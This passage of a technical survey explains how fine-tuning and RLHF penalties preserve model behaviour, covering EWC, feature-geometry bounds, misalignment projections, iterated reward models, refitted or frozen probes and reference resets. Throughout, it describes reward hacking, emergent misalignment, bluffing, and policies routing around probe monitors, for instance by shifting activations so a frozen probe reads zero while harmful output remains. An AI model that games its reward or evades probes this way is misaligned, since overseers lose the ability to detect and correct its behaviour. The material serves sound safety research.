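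L2-SP treats every weight alike. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a more selective penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC multiplies each squared change by the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. It therefore penalizes changes more heavily in weights that matter more to the old task.

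Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A penalty that held every weight equally strongly left the network too little room to learn the second task, but weighting the penalty by Fisher information let it learn that task without forgetting the first. In a sequence of ten Atari games, a network without EWC never learned to play more than one.

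The same idea can protect safety training. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use Fisher information to find sensitive directions in weight space and penalize changes along them. They add further penalties to keep the new task's changes separate, and report that the combination reduced the loss of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

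But distance between weights is an imperfect measure of how much features change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that many settings of the weights give the same performance, so a model can move far without behaving differently. A small move can also have a large effect. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes small networks in which a unit meant for a new feature starts with weights near zero. Under L2-SP, training can turn such a unit in almost any direction with little penalty, and larger output weights can then amplify the unit's effect.

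If a unit's input weights have a length of 0.001, turning them by 90 degrees adds only 0.000002 to the sum of squared changes. Multiplying its output weight by a thousand then brings the unit to full strength, which adds nothing to the penalty if the penalty doesn't cover that weight. This helped in the experiments, where the aim was to learn a new feature, but it would make an unwanted feature equally easy to learn.

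*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) reports a strong correlation between how far an image model's activations move during fine-tuning and how much the model forgets. It therefore proposes penalizing that distance directly.

### Scale, shape and head

PRISM, Lin and Sun's method, also works on activations and includes a bound that relates them to the model's loss. A language model's last layer, its output head, is a table H with one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final activations, or features, by a column gives that token's score. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

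If the correct token is y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

> Σ pⱼ · (hⱼ − h_y), summed over all tokens j

where pⱼ is the probability of token j and hⱼ its column. The probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to at most 1, so this gradient can never be longer than K, the largest distance between any two columns. Moving the features by a distance d therefore changes the loss by at most K · d. For Llama-3.1-8B, K is 2.61, compared with 133.8 from a more standard argument.

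The next step measures how far the features have moved on average. Let ρ₀ and ρₜ be the typical length of a feature vector in the base model and in the current model (the root mean square over all tokens). Ω is the sum of products of matching entries in the two tables of features, divided by the overall sizes of both tables. Expanding the square gives

> average squared distance = (ρ₀ − ρₜ)² + 2ρ₀ρₜ(1 − Ω)

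The first term is the change in scale and the second the change in shape. If the head has changed too, a third term accounts for the difference between the two heads, weighted by how much the features use each direction. The full bound is

> |change in average loss| ≤ K · √[(ρ₀ − ρₜ)² + 2ρ₀ρₜ(1 − Ω)] + √2 · ‖Σ^½(H₀ − Hₜ)‖

where Σ records how the current features are spread across directions.

Separating the terms helps locate damage. When Lin and Sun compressed Llama-3.1-8B to roughly 2 bits per weight, the scale term on a set of exam questions was about 24 and the shape term was about 9,000. In a version of Qwen3-8B whose head was also compressed, the head accounted for three quarters of the bound on a reading-comprehension benchmark.

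The bound is far too loose to be a useful guarantee. After one fine-tuning run, the loss on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, had changed by 2.58 nats per token, while the bound was 261. Guessing uniformly among all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of only 11.8. If the scale did not change, guaranteeing a change in loss below 0.1 nats would require 1 − Ω to stay below about 4 in 100 million. Lin and Sun explain that the bound applies the worst-case sensitivity to every token and does not account for increases and decreases in loss that cancel out. They use it to rank models, and its ranking of fine-tuning checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.83 with the measured change in loss.

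### Why the head stays frozen

Lin and Sun fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This includes the head, so the head term is exactly zero and each direction in the final features has a fixed meaning.

Suppose the features for some text are (1, 0), and the head uses the first number as the score for token A and the second as the score for token B, so A scores higher. Rotating the features a quarter turn gives (0, 1), and B scores higher. If training can also rotate the head to match, it can restore the original scores and behavior.

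If the head is trainable, comparing features in fixed coordinates can show a large change even when behaviour hasn't changed. Rotating one set of features to best match the other before comparing them can miss a real change. In the example, it would give a perfect match even if the head had stayed in place and every prediction had flipped. Freezing the head and comparing features in their original coordinates avoids both errors, because rotating the last layer's features then both changes the predictions and lowers Ω.

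Even with a frozen head, the activations of earlier layers can rotate if later weights compensate, which matters for a probe placed on those layers.

### Results against forgetting

Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured forgetting as the average absolute change in loss on five other benchmarks. In their main run, the penalty λ(1 − Ω) with λ at 1 reduced forgetting from 0.843 to 0.681, or by 19%. Experience replay, which here adds the ordinary training loss on the same 32 sequences, reduced it by 9%. A separate round with three runs per method added other anchors:

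| Method | Forgetting | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Experience replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| PRISM's shape penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Training only the top 16 layers | 0.404 | 0.924 |

Both weight anchors did only slightly better than replay, which supports the argument that they hold features indirectly. The choice of the 32 sequences hardly mattered, since forgetting stayed between 0.666 and 0.716 across four draws at each of three sizes.

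Lin and Sun compared the penalty with replay on 32 sequences, all from held-out TruthfulQA data. Holding the features in place on those sequences worked better than training on them. Replay usually means mixing in examples of the old tasks, however, and the experiment did not test how the penalty compares with that.

Training only the top 16 layers, shown in the last row of the table, improved on ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, which also weakens the case for the method. Lin and Sun attribute the low forgetting to learning the new task less well. The loss of 0.924 is higher than 0.872, but still lower than the loss without any penalty.

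The penalty did not help in every setting. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it raised the average Ω on the five benchmarks from 0.93 to 0.98, but forgetting rose from 0.179 to 0.195. The mismatch was clearest on the exam questions, where Ω improved from 0.874 to 0.976 while the change in loss grew from 0.353 to 0.500. Training had preserved the measured geometry but lost more of the ability that the geometry was supposed to protect. On Qwen3-8B, where fine-tuning already barely changed the geometry, the penalty had no effect beyond noise.

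### What Ω leaves free

Doubling every feature leaves Ω at exactly 1, because Ω divides by the overall size of each table. But the head is linear, so doubling the features also doubles every score, which changes the predictions by squaring the odds between any two tokens.

If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012. When the second token is correct, the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.4 nats. A KL penalty for this change would be about 0.066 nats per token, or 6.6 nats over 100 such tokens, while λ(1 − Ω) would stay at zero.

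This freedom hardly mattered in Lin and Sun's fine-tuning runs because the typical length of the features never changed by more than 7%. Adding the scale term of their bound to the penalty would penalize larger changes, but they tested only the shape term.

Changes confined to a few tokens are harder to catch. If the features of one token in a thousand reverse direction and the rest don't change, Ω falls only to 0.998. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.002, tiny next to a task loss of about 0.9. Erasing a direction that carries 0.1% of the features' squared length gives an even smaller penalty, about 0.0005. A rare behaviour could depend on either kind of change.

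### Holding chosen directions or features

Other methods select which parts of the geometry to hold. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. The method protects the k strongest pairs with the penalty

> λ · ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W⁰)Vₖ‖²

Here W⁰ is the pretrained matrix, and Uₖ and Vₖ hold its k strongest output and input directions. When k is at its maximum, the penalty becomes an L2 anchor on all the weights. Very large values of k limited learning. The default k is 768.

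The experiments trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others, covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety. The average scores were:

| Model | Mathematics: before, ordinary training, with penalty | Other benchmarks: before, ordinary training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6, 25.7, 26.0 | 41.6, 43.3, 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5, 37.8, 39.2 | 54.1, 52.7, 53.4 |
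| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7, 25.7, 26.9 | 47.3, 41.1, 42.8 |

The penalty reduced the drift in hidden activations but took 6% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning. On the smallest model, it prevented only about a quarter of the performance loss on other benchmarks.

The formula covers only how the matrix maps protected inputs to protected outputs. For example, suppose a matrix triples its first input and leaves its second unchanged, and only the first input-output pair is protected. Training could change the matrix so that an input of (1, 0) gives (3, 3) instead of (3, 0). The output has turned by 45 degrees, but the penalty is zero because the first number is still 3. In the experiments, the strongest directions did rotate less, so training caused less of this rotation than the formula allows.

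In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) anchor individual features instead. CLIP matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An entry might stand for "ladder" or "red paint". They train the autoencoder on the original CLIP model and freeze it. During fine-tuning, one penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express, and another discourages activating features that were inactive for the same image in the original model.

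Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, left 19% of the original features active. The frozen dictionary then approximated the new activations less accurately than a list of zeros. A plain penalty on squared distance between activations preserved 67% of the features, and the dictionary-based penalty preserved 78%.

This made almost no difference to accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. The average was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 64.5% with the plain distance penalty and 64.6% with the dictionary. The dictionary did better on wildlife photographs from new locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7, though its three runs varied by 1.6 points.

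The plain penalty's result also suggests that summary measures such as Ω may miss changes in a model's features. A third of the active features had changed, but a standard similarity score between the model's activations and the original model's still rounded to 1.00, the value for identical activations.

### Meeting a geometric target emptily

Oskin's experiments show how far training can satisfy a geometric penalty without producing the intended structure. Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters from scratch. The penalty applies the output head to each layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, and measures the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. Any departure from a target angle increases the loss.

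In one experiment the target was 0 degrees at every layer, so that each layer would already point toward the final answer. Six of 15 runs produced usable models, which came close to the target with little loss of quality. They scored 0.258 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 0.266 for ordinary models.

Inside these models, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contributed +9,103 to the score of the final answer on average. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, contributed −8,113. In ordinary models, the feed-forward layers contributed +255 and the attention layers almost nothing. Training had met the angle target by adding large opposing contributions, and a final normalization step scaled what remained to a reasonable size.

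Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information across tokens, which would blur the prediction if that information already pointed toward particular output tokens. Ordinary models avoid this by averaging in directions that the output head ignores. The penalty forced models out of those directions, so they used attention to cancel the blur.

A penalty on whole probability distributions failed more visibly. As Oskin increased the penalty's weight, the LAMBADA score fell steadily from 0.271 to 0.142. Developers would notice this drop in ordinary tests, but Oskin found the cancellation only by tracing the contributions of individual layers.

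A second experiment set the target angle at 90 degrees for the first six layers and 0 degrees for the last six, a more pronounced version of the pattern in ordinary models. Six of the eight runs collapsed. The other two matched the target angles equally well, but one reached nearly normal quality while the other was barely usable, with a LAMBADA score of 0.161.

They differed in how many dimensions their early layers used. Oskin counts these with the participation ratio:

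> (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along direction i. If all the variance is spread equally over two directions, the ratio is 2. In the weaker model it stayed near 2 through the first four layers. A model can make its activations point away from the head by discarding most of what they contain, and the penalty does not charge for the loss.

Oskin then kept the same angle penalty and added a fixed random rotation of the activations at the midpoint of the network. The rotation has no trainable weights and applies on every pass, so training doesn't have to learn to rotate the activations between the two halves. Seven of eight runs gave usable models, versus two of eight with the penalty alone. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The usable models had normal quality, and their early layers used about 54 effective dimensions. A simpler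 rotation, which swaps neighbouring activations and flips some signs, gave usable models in nine of nine runs. Ordinary training without the penalty did so in five of nine, so part of the failure rate comes from the training recipe.

The output head in these models was trainable, and the penalty measured angles against the model's own changing predictions. The experiments therefore test angle penalties but don't show that a frozen head fails. PRISM's frozen head and stored features would penalize some of these solutions. For example, if the final features collapsed to two dimensions, they could no longer match stored features that spread over many. But Ω depends only on the final features, so huge contributions that cancel before the last layer would leave it unchanged.

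### Removing directions instead of penalizing them

Like Oskin's rotation, a projection is part of the model's computation and not a cost in the loss. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used one against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. (Feature-distance penalties have also faced this test, with results that depend on where the penalty applies.)

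Nadaf first looked for directions linked to such behaviour in a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, or subspace. Adding this subspace to the untouched model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers broadly misaligned, so the directions affect behaviour.

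If the columns of S are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the projection replaces the activations h with

> h − S·Sᵀ·h

which removes everything that lies along those directions. Nadaf applied it on every pass during fine-tuning. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

Another experiment applied the same projection to the gradient of the weight matrices that write into the activations, so that training could not change those matrices along the protected directions. The rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection.

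Holding those weights constant doesn't hold the activations constant, because a layer's output also depends on its input. Suppose a matrix adds twice its second input to a protected direction. If earlier layers raise that input from 0 to 3, the matrix adds 6, although none of its protected weights have changed. The activation projection would remove the 6, whatever its source.

The two experiments projected at different locations and also trained different numbers of weight matrix types, seven in the activation runs and only two in the gradient runs. Nadaf found that the activation projection eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, reducing the model's adherence to it from 0.902 to 0.000. The projection may have prevented the model from representing a reckless adviser at all, which would stop the broad misalignment without separating it from the narrow task. The same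 projection did not impair a harmless fine-tuning task.

Constraining weights can have some effect if the directions come from the weights themselves. Nadaf built a second subspace from the weight changes of models that had already become misaligned, and stopped training from writing into it. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request.

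Timing also mattered. Applying the activation projection only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, removed 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which pushing activations away from a similar direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the push made the activations negative along that direction, which gave training something to compensate for.

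## Updating the scorer as the model changes

The KL penalty and PRISM limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Without this limit, the policy's text and activations drift away from those used to train the reward model or probe. Another approach is to allow this drift and retrain the scorer as the policy changes.

Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. Advocates of updating can accept this. They argue that developers can see from the policy's responses which of the scorer's errors matter, and can correct those errors as they appear instead of trying to find them all in advance.

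### Retraining reward models

Ackermann and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors, who updated the reward model during training with new data from the current policy. In what researchers now call iterated RLHF, developers train the reward model and the policy in repeated rounds, each using new comparisons of the latest policy's responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, so they could compare the proxy reward with a stand-in for the true reward throughout. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

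In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy's divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with every tested method of combining the data or the reward models. The KL penalty explains little of this improvement, because at 200 nats the square-root bound from the earlier section allows a change of 20 standard deviations.

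The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Using only the newest comparisons or averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well, although larger reward models narrowed that gap. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds.

These results also depended on restarting the policy from the original model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues carried the policy over instead, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's narrowed range of responses, which left further training few alternatives to reinforce. Training can therefore fail to undo a bad habit even when a new reward model penalizes it.

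Collecting human comparisons is slow. For mathematics, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used a program that compares final answers with known solutions. On a test set, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. They therefore used it to pick out a correct response to each problem. A separate language model rewrote that response to reach a wrong answer, and the program checked that the new answer was wrong. After each policy update, they trained the reward model to score the correct version higher than the wrong one.

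With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 58% to below 52% around step 120, but it held steady when the reward model was updated.

Counselling and creative writing have no such program. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model frozen for these tasks and update a list of penalties alongside it:

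> training reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of listed behaviours in the response)

Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses and their scores and can add one behaviour to the list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and behaviours that no longer appear are removed.

A 35-billion-parameter policy trained on the reward model alone for 200 steps peaked at 3.69 on an outside counselling benchmark and then fell to 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without the penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. The penalties slowed over-optimization and raised the peak scores, but scores still fell somewhat after the peak.

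The habits that spread without penalties were often trivial. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Even with the penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until the list included an entry that explicitly covered it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, but this did not prevent hacking; the policy can still find and exploit errors that such a correction doesn't cover.

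### Refitting probes after every step

Representation drift can make a probe go stale even if the policy's text doesn't change. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues tested how much refitting helps, with probes as the only signal for better behaviour. At each step the policy answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful (or, in the honesty runs, prompts that call for lying). The loss is

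> average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β · KL(base ‖ policy)

where zₖ is the score from probe k. The first part is a hinge loss. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token at −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The score is attached. The KL term covers only harmless exchanges and puts the base model first.

They compared a single linear probe with several alternatives, including a set of 16 non-linear probes, any one of which can flag a token. For harmfulness, they chose two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset.

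With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how far a response provides the harmful help requested. Training had routed around the penalty. Libon and colleagues then continued training the probes after every model update, for 2,000 steps with the single probe and 500 with the set of 16. This table gives harmfulness on 40 separate requests that played no part in choosing when to stop:

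| Model | Before training | Single probe: frozen, updated | Set of 16: frozen, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53, 0.22 | 0.63, 0.05 |

All the trained models kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. On Mistral, direct preference optimization reduced harmfulness to 0.15 with 750 preference pairs and to 0.11 with 5,000.

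In their honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using probes trained on honest and deceptive responses. They evaluated it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict those it gives when asked plainly. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

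The honesty evidence is weaker than the harmfulness evidence. Each score comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 0.05. Libon and colleagues also used the same prompts to choose which checkpoint to report, which favours high scores. They report honesty results only for updated probes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating.

### What the trained models wrote

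The models with low harmfulness scores explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Some responses reinterpreted the request, as when the Llama model answered a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, for example, the Llama model said it would provide one and then counted from 1 to 61. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text.

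StrongREJECT correctly gives such a response a low score because it helps no one do harm. But developers who wanted clear refusals did not get them. Libon and colleagues point out that a probe objective doesn't specify what a good response looks like. The honesty runs did not have this problem. When asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained Qwen model challenged the premise and stayed coherent.

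The harmlessness was also easy to erase. Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations raised one Llama model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, went only from 0.11 to 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that further training overrides the small set of added weights that their method trains. On the other hand, removing the directions associated with refusal, which took the original Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, changed the updated-probe models by no more than 0.07. (Whether probes still work after such training matters to those who would keep them for inspection, and the section on that position takes it up.)

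### Moving the reference model

The reference model in a KL penalty can also change during training. A reference reset replaces it with the current policy, and the penalty is then measured from the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset the reference every 200 steps.

The formula for the best policy shows what resets do in the long run. Up to rescaling, the best policy after one round is

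> π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by the same factor again, which gives exp(2r/β). After k rounds,

> πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/k))

If every round converges and the reward stays the same, k rounds with anchor resets produce the policy that is optimal for a single run with the penalty weight reduced from β to β/k.

Suppose the reference model writes the exploit once in a million responses, the exploit's reward advantage is 1, and β is 0.5. One round multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which leaves it very rare. Five rounds multiply them by e¹⁰, which raises its frequency to 2%, and after seven rounds the policy uses it about 55% of the time. The exploit can become this common because the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

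Resets should therefore do no better than a lower β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. They compared a run with resets and β at 0.3 to a run without resets and β at 0.06. According to the formula, the two runs should match after five rounds. Their proxy rewards were similar at about that point, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β step by step, so that each round had the same best policy as under resets, produced only part of this improvement.

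Across four models, the true reward model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries at these rates:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

These runs put the KL penalty in the loss. If they used the K3 estimator, as GRPO normally does, the penalty had the gradient of the reversed divergence. The equivalence with β/k is then only approximate, and some of the gap could come from the implementation.

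### Flat optima and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the path that training takes. They argue that resets steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to a response, such as odd formatting, raises its score. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so a large difference between the proxy scores of two such responses must be an error.

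They turn this into a bound. Suppose similar responses differ in true reward by at most a, but the policy produces, with probability P, pairs of similar responses whose proxy scores differ by more than K. If K is larger than a, the reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

> 2 · [σ(K) − σ(a)]² · P

where σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted chance of being preferred. With K at 2, a at 0.5 and P at 10%, the excess is at least 0.013 nats. Fewer such pairs make this source of error smaller.

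A policy at a flat optimum, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward, should produce fewer responses that the reward model misjudges. The proof covers continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and Ackermann and colleagues rely on experiments for text. In one run, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient shrank, so each new round began in a region where the reward model was more accurate. This also explains why longer rounds worked better, though they required more computation.

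Resets produce flatness indirectly, so Ackermann and colleagues also aimed for it directly, with an objective that drops the KL penalty:

> maximize (proxy reward) − γ · ‖gradient of the average proxy reward‖²

To estimate the effect of the second term, they compute the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and divide the difference by the size of the shift. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

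On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred the models' responses to reference responses at these rates:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
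| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets lost their advantage here and did worse than the plain KL penalty on the two larger models. Gradient regularization helped most when the scorer was unreliable. On grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a policy of the same size reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization and 55.5% with a KL penalty. With no regularization, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization when using the most accurate of three reward models.

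This method tries to keep the policy where the existing scorer is accurate, without updating the scorer or a reference model. That works if most of the scorer's errors are sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even encourage hacking in broad regions where the reward is wrong, which their theory doesn't cover. The small gradient would then mislead anyone monitoring it.

### What keeps an updated scorer accurate

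Whether a scorer needs fresh labels depends on what has changed. Libon and colleagues never label the policy's new responses. They run the current model over the same 1,500 labelled responses and refit the probe to the new activations. A harmful response remains harmful whichever model processes it, so the old labels stay valid. (A frozen reader, the subject of the next section, would make even this refitting unnecessary.)

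Old labels can't show whether a new kind of text is good. For that reason, Wolf and colleagues had to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, and Baldo and colleagues had to examine new samples. The disrupted text in the harmlessness experiments may have the same cause. The probes learned to separate ordinary harmful responses from ordinary benign ones, and a list of bare numbers resembles neither. Labelling some of the policy's own responses during training might have helped, but the experiments didn't include this.

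The scorer must also change faster than the policy can exploit it. For a probe with an attached score, that leaves very little time. In one run with a frozen probe, the activations of harmful responses crossed to the safe side over the first five model updates. Refitting after every update kept up, and fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well as continuing from the old one. A policy that can only change its text usually takes longer, as the collapse near step 120 in Hong and colleagues' experiment suggests. (Experiments that vary the refresh rate, on bird photographs, come up in the section on what a probe reads.)

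The scorer and model can still drift together even when the scorer is updated often. This is clearest with reference resets. Each reset copies the current policy into the reference model without separating good changes from bad ones, so the KL penalty returns to zero even for exploits the policy has already learned. In the seven-round example, another reset would make an exploit used in 55% of responses part of the new reference.

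The other methods avoid this by tying their updates to something the policy doesn't control. Hong and colleagues also reset the reference model at every iteration, but they keep correcting their reward model with known answers. Libon and colleagues use fixed labels and a KL penalty to the original model. Wolf and colleagues use a separate judge whose preferences never change, unlike those of real human judges. In each case, the anchor has moved from the scorer's weights to the source of the labels, and errors in that source will pass into every update. Baldo and colleagues' penalties can likewise cover only what the language model writing them identifies as a problem.

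Even with good labels, an updated scorer may be accurate only on the behavior that one policy produced during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work by McKinney and colleagues, who found that reward functions learned alongside a policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper also tested its own repaired reward functions on new policies. They generally worked, but in a glucose-monitoring simulation the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

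## Freezing both the scorer and the model it reads

When frozen probes failed in Libon and colleagues' experiments, the activations they read had changed. Instead of refitting the probes, developers can apply them to a frozen copy of the model. The policy writes a response, the copy processes the finished text, and the probes score the copy's activations, so the policy can change its score only by changing what it writes.

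A probe's cutoff can become wrong as a model trains, even when training never uses the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) follows models that learned to bluff during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A probe fitted to one starting model separated problems with a derivable answer from problems without one with 99% accuracy, where a positive score meant "derivable". In ten runs that went wrong, the average score of the underivable problems ended up between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff misclassified a typical one as derivable. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and the probe still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92 to 99% of the time, so a new cutoff would have corrected most of the errors. If the probe had read a frozen copy of the starting model, the same prompts would have kept their original scores.

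### Two ways for a penalty to fall

Let z(y) be the probe's score for a response y, and let ρ turn that score into a cost that is never negative. The penalty is the average cost, Σ π(y) · ρ(z(y)). If the probe reads the policy itself, both factors depend on the policy's weights, and the product rule gives

> ∇ penalty = average of [ρ(z(y)) · ∇ ln π(y)] + average of [ρ′(z(y)) · ∇z(y)]

Fel and colleagues derive this for scores at every token, with later tokens discounted. The two terms match the routes described earlier. The sampling term, on the left, makes high-scoring responses rarer, and the activation term, on the right, lowers the score of a fixed response.

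A simple example is a policy with two weights and two possible responses, a harmless A and a harmful B. The weight u sets the probability of B, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The weight v affects only the activations, and B's score is 4 − 4v. The penalty for B equals its score, or zero if the score is negative, and A has no penalty. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 2.

The gradient is then p(1 − p) × 4 = 1 for u and −4p = −2 for v. With an attached score, one training step of size 0.1 lowers u to −0.1 and raises v to 0.2. B's probability falls only from 50% to 47.5%, while its score falls from 4 to 3.2. After six steps the score is below zero and the penalty is zero, but the policy still writes B 42% of the time.

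Detaching the score removes the activation term, so only u changes. After six steps, the policy writes B 36% of the time. The penalty on B is still 4, so training keeps making B less likely, and after about 270 steps the policy writes it less than 1% of the time.

A frozen copy gives the same numbers in this example until something else moves v. Suppose the task reward, or a side effect of some other update, pushes v to 1. A detached probe on the policy now scores B at zero, so the penalty stops working. The copy has its own v, which is still zero, so B still gets a penalty of 4.

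| Reader | Sampling term | Activation term | Can other updates change the score of the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, attached score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy, detached score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen copy | Yes | No | No |

An attached score doesn't always fail. In the example, v affects the penalty more than u does. If B's score were 4 − v instead, training in small steps would reduce B to about 0.1% before the penalty vanished. The result depends largely on whether the activations or the behaviour are easier to change, which developers rarely know in advance.

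### Probes as rewards

A reward model is already a separate, frozen reader of text, and Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside one. People who compare responses may prefer those that agree with them, and reward models can pick up the same preference. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe to recognize sycophantic responses from the reward model's activations, then subtracted its score S from the reward R:

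> new reward = R − λ · S

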